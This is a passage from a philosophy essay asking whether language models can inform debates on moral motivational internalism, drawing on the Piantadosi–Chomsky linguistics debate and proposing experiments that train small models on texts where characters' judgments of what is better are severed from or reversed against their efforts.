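Some questions about models can be answered even if s stays in dispute. One is whether evaluation and pursuit can be separated in a working system. "Evaluation" here means only what a model does when it compares outcomes, gives reasons and handles new cases, and "pursuit" means its tendency to bring outcomes about. The experiment with two interventions described earlier would answer the question for one model. A clean separation would refute the claim that any system able to evaluate must do so with states that also drive it, and believers in besires would have to say what is special about human evaluation. If the two couldn't be separated, the result would apply only to one way of building a model.

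Another is whether a model's efforts change when its evaluations do, without further training, as in the Change test. If argument alone persuaded a model that the museum matters more, and it then wrote a better essay for the museum, something already in the model must connect its evaluations with its efforts in general, since nobody had trained it to work for museums. That connection could still be a separate desire to promote the good, but the result would rule out the suggestion that the model has only particular attachments, such as to patients or pandas.

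The question closest to the philosophical dispute is whether someone can use "better" competently and be entirely unmoved by it. Roskies thinks the damaged brain region is needed to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them. Adults who injure it keep the concepts they had learned, just as people with damage to the hippocampus keep their old memories but struggle to form new ones. But people who suffer the damage early in life don't learn moral concepts properly. One might conclude that nobody can learn what "better" means without first being moved by something good.

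If a model had never had any moral motivation but could still apply a moral word to unfamiliar cases and correct other people's mistakes, it would show that competent use of the word doesn't require such motivation. Internalists could reply that competent use isn't enough for having the concept, as Smith does about a blind woman who uses color words reliably. They would then have to explain what the model lacks by citing something other than motivation.

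### A precedent in linguistics

Linguists have recently had a similar argument about what artificial systems can show. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, attacks Noam Chomsky's view that children can learn a language only because they are born with constraints on what its grammar can be. Language models learn grammar without such constraints built in. When Piantadosi asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, it correctly moved the second "is" to the front.

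Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than a model is trained on. Linguists want to explain how children manage with so little. Piantadosi himself says it will be important to see how well models do with human-sized amounts of data. Millière and Buckner sensibly argue that models cast doubt on the claim that nobody could learn syntax from data even in principle, but don't directly challenge the argument that children, with the data they have, need innate help.

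Unconditional internalism claims that nobody can make a moral judgment without being at least somewhat motivated to act on it. A single system that made such a judgment with no motivation would be the right kind of evidence against this claim, however unlike a human being the system was. It wouldn't explain why moral judgments motivate people, just as ChatGPT doesn't explain how a three-year-old learns to ask questions.

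Piantadosi uses models this way when he discusses thought. Early models wrote grammatically but were easy to trip up with logical puzzles, and he takes this to show that language and thinking are logically separable. To argue that they are separate in people, he turns to patients with aphasia, who have lost much of their language but can often still do mathematics and reason about other minds. Evidence about motivation could be divided in the same way, with models used as evidence of what is possible and patients as evidence of what happens in humans.

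He also makes a bolder claim, that language models are themselves theories of language. He compares training a model to choosing between two laws of gravity. A physicist can write one equation that contains both laws, with a number that sets the weight of each, and use measurements to determine that number. In his view, engineers who fit billions of such numbers to text are likewise comparing theories of language. The claim does not extend to motivation, because text records what people say about their motives and efforts, and a model fitted to it is at best a theory of how people write about being motivated.

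The comparison also makes the evidence about models look stronger than it is. Any English speaker can see that the question about the accordion is grammatical, whatever they think of Chomsky, but nobody can see in the same way that a model has judged one outcome better. Even with this advantage, linguists haven't reached agreement. *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success* (Hao, 2025) responds to a call for Chomsky's followers to be more rigorous. It argues that their crisis has little to do with rigor and reflects their limited social ambitions.

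Linguists have made better progress by controlling models' training data. Millière and Buckner describe a study by Ahuja and colleagues in which models trained only on sentences with the verb right next to its subject still made verbs agree with subjects many words away, so they can't simply have memorized examples. Other researchers train small models on closer to the amount of language a child hears, and remove particular constructions to test whether the models can learn them from indirect evidence.

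### Training without the human pattern

Researchers could use the same method to test whether models copy the connection between judging an outcome better and trying to bring it about. They would train three sets of small models from scratch, each on a different kind of text, with the same length and subjects and nearly the same vocabulary across all three. In the ordinary texts, characters usually work for the outcomes they call better. In the "severed" texts, characters discuss what is better just as often and as intelligently, but what they call better has no bearing on what they work for. In the "reversed" texts, they usually work for what they call worse.

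Every model would then receive the same further training on simple tasks, such as collecting tokens in a maze, with no mention of what is good or bad. Next the researchers would check whether each model could use "better" competently, by giving it new comparisons to make and flawed arguments to correct. Only the models that passed would enter the final test, in which collecting more tokens would bring about an outcome the model had called better, or one it had called worse.

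If the ordinary models collected more tokens for the better outcomes, the severed ones made no distinction, and the reversed ones collected more for the worse outcomes, effort would pass both parts of Lederman and Mahowald's test. We would then have good reason to think that any connection between judgment and effort in today's models also comes from their training texts, and that connection would be very weak evidence for internalism. It would be more surprising if the severed models worked harder for the outcomes they called better, since nothing in their texts or later training would have taught them to. That result would give some support to Cholbi's idea that motivation belongs to the judgment itself.

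The severed models could also be examples of the competent but unmoved user of "better". But a defender of deferred internalism has a strong objection, which is that the severed texts are just what the unmoved society in Tresan and Dreier's thought experiment would write. If we hesitate to say that its members have moral opinions, we should also hesitate to say that a model has learned any from such texts.

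A fourth set of texts would avoid this. Human characters would act on their judgments, but there would also be robots who discuss what is better as well as anyone and whose judgments never affect their work. The researchers would then have the trained model answer as one of the robots. The model would have learned "better" from people who care about what is better, so its community would meet Tresan's condition, but the model might still not be motivated by its own judgments. If it weren't, unconditional internalists would have to explain what the robot fails to understand.

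The study would be difficult to carry out. Ordinary words such as "generous", "tempting" and "reluctantly" connect evaluation with motivation even when nobody in the story does anything, and removing all of them could leave too little for a model to learn from. Researchers would probably need another language model to rewrite so much text, and it might restore the usual connection unnoticed. To check for this, they could have people read a sample of the rewritten stories and guess what each character will do next from what that character calls better. If the readers guessed correctly more often than chance, the stories would need more editing before training.
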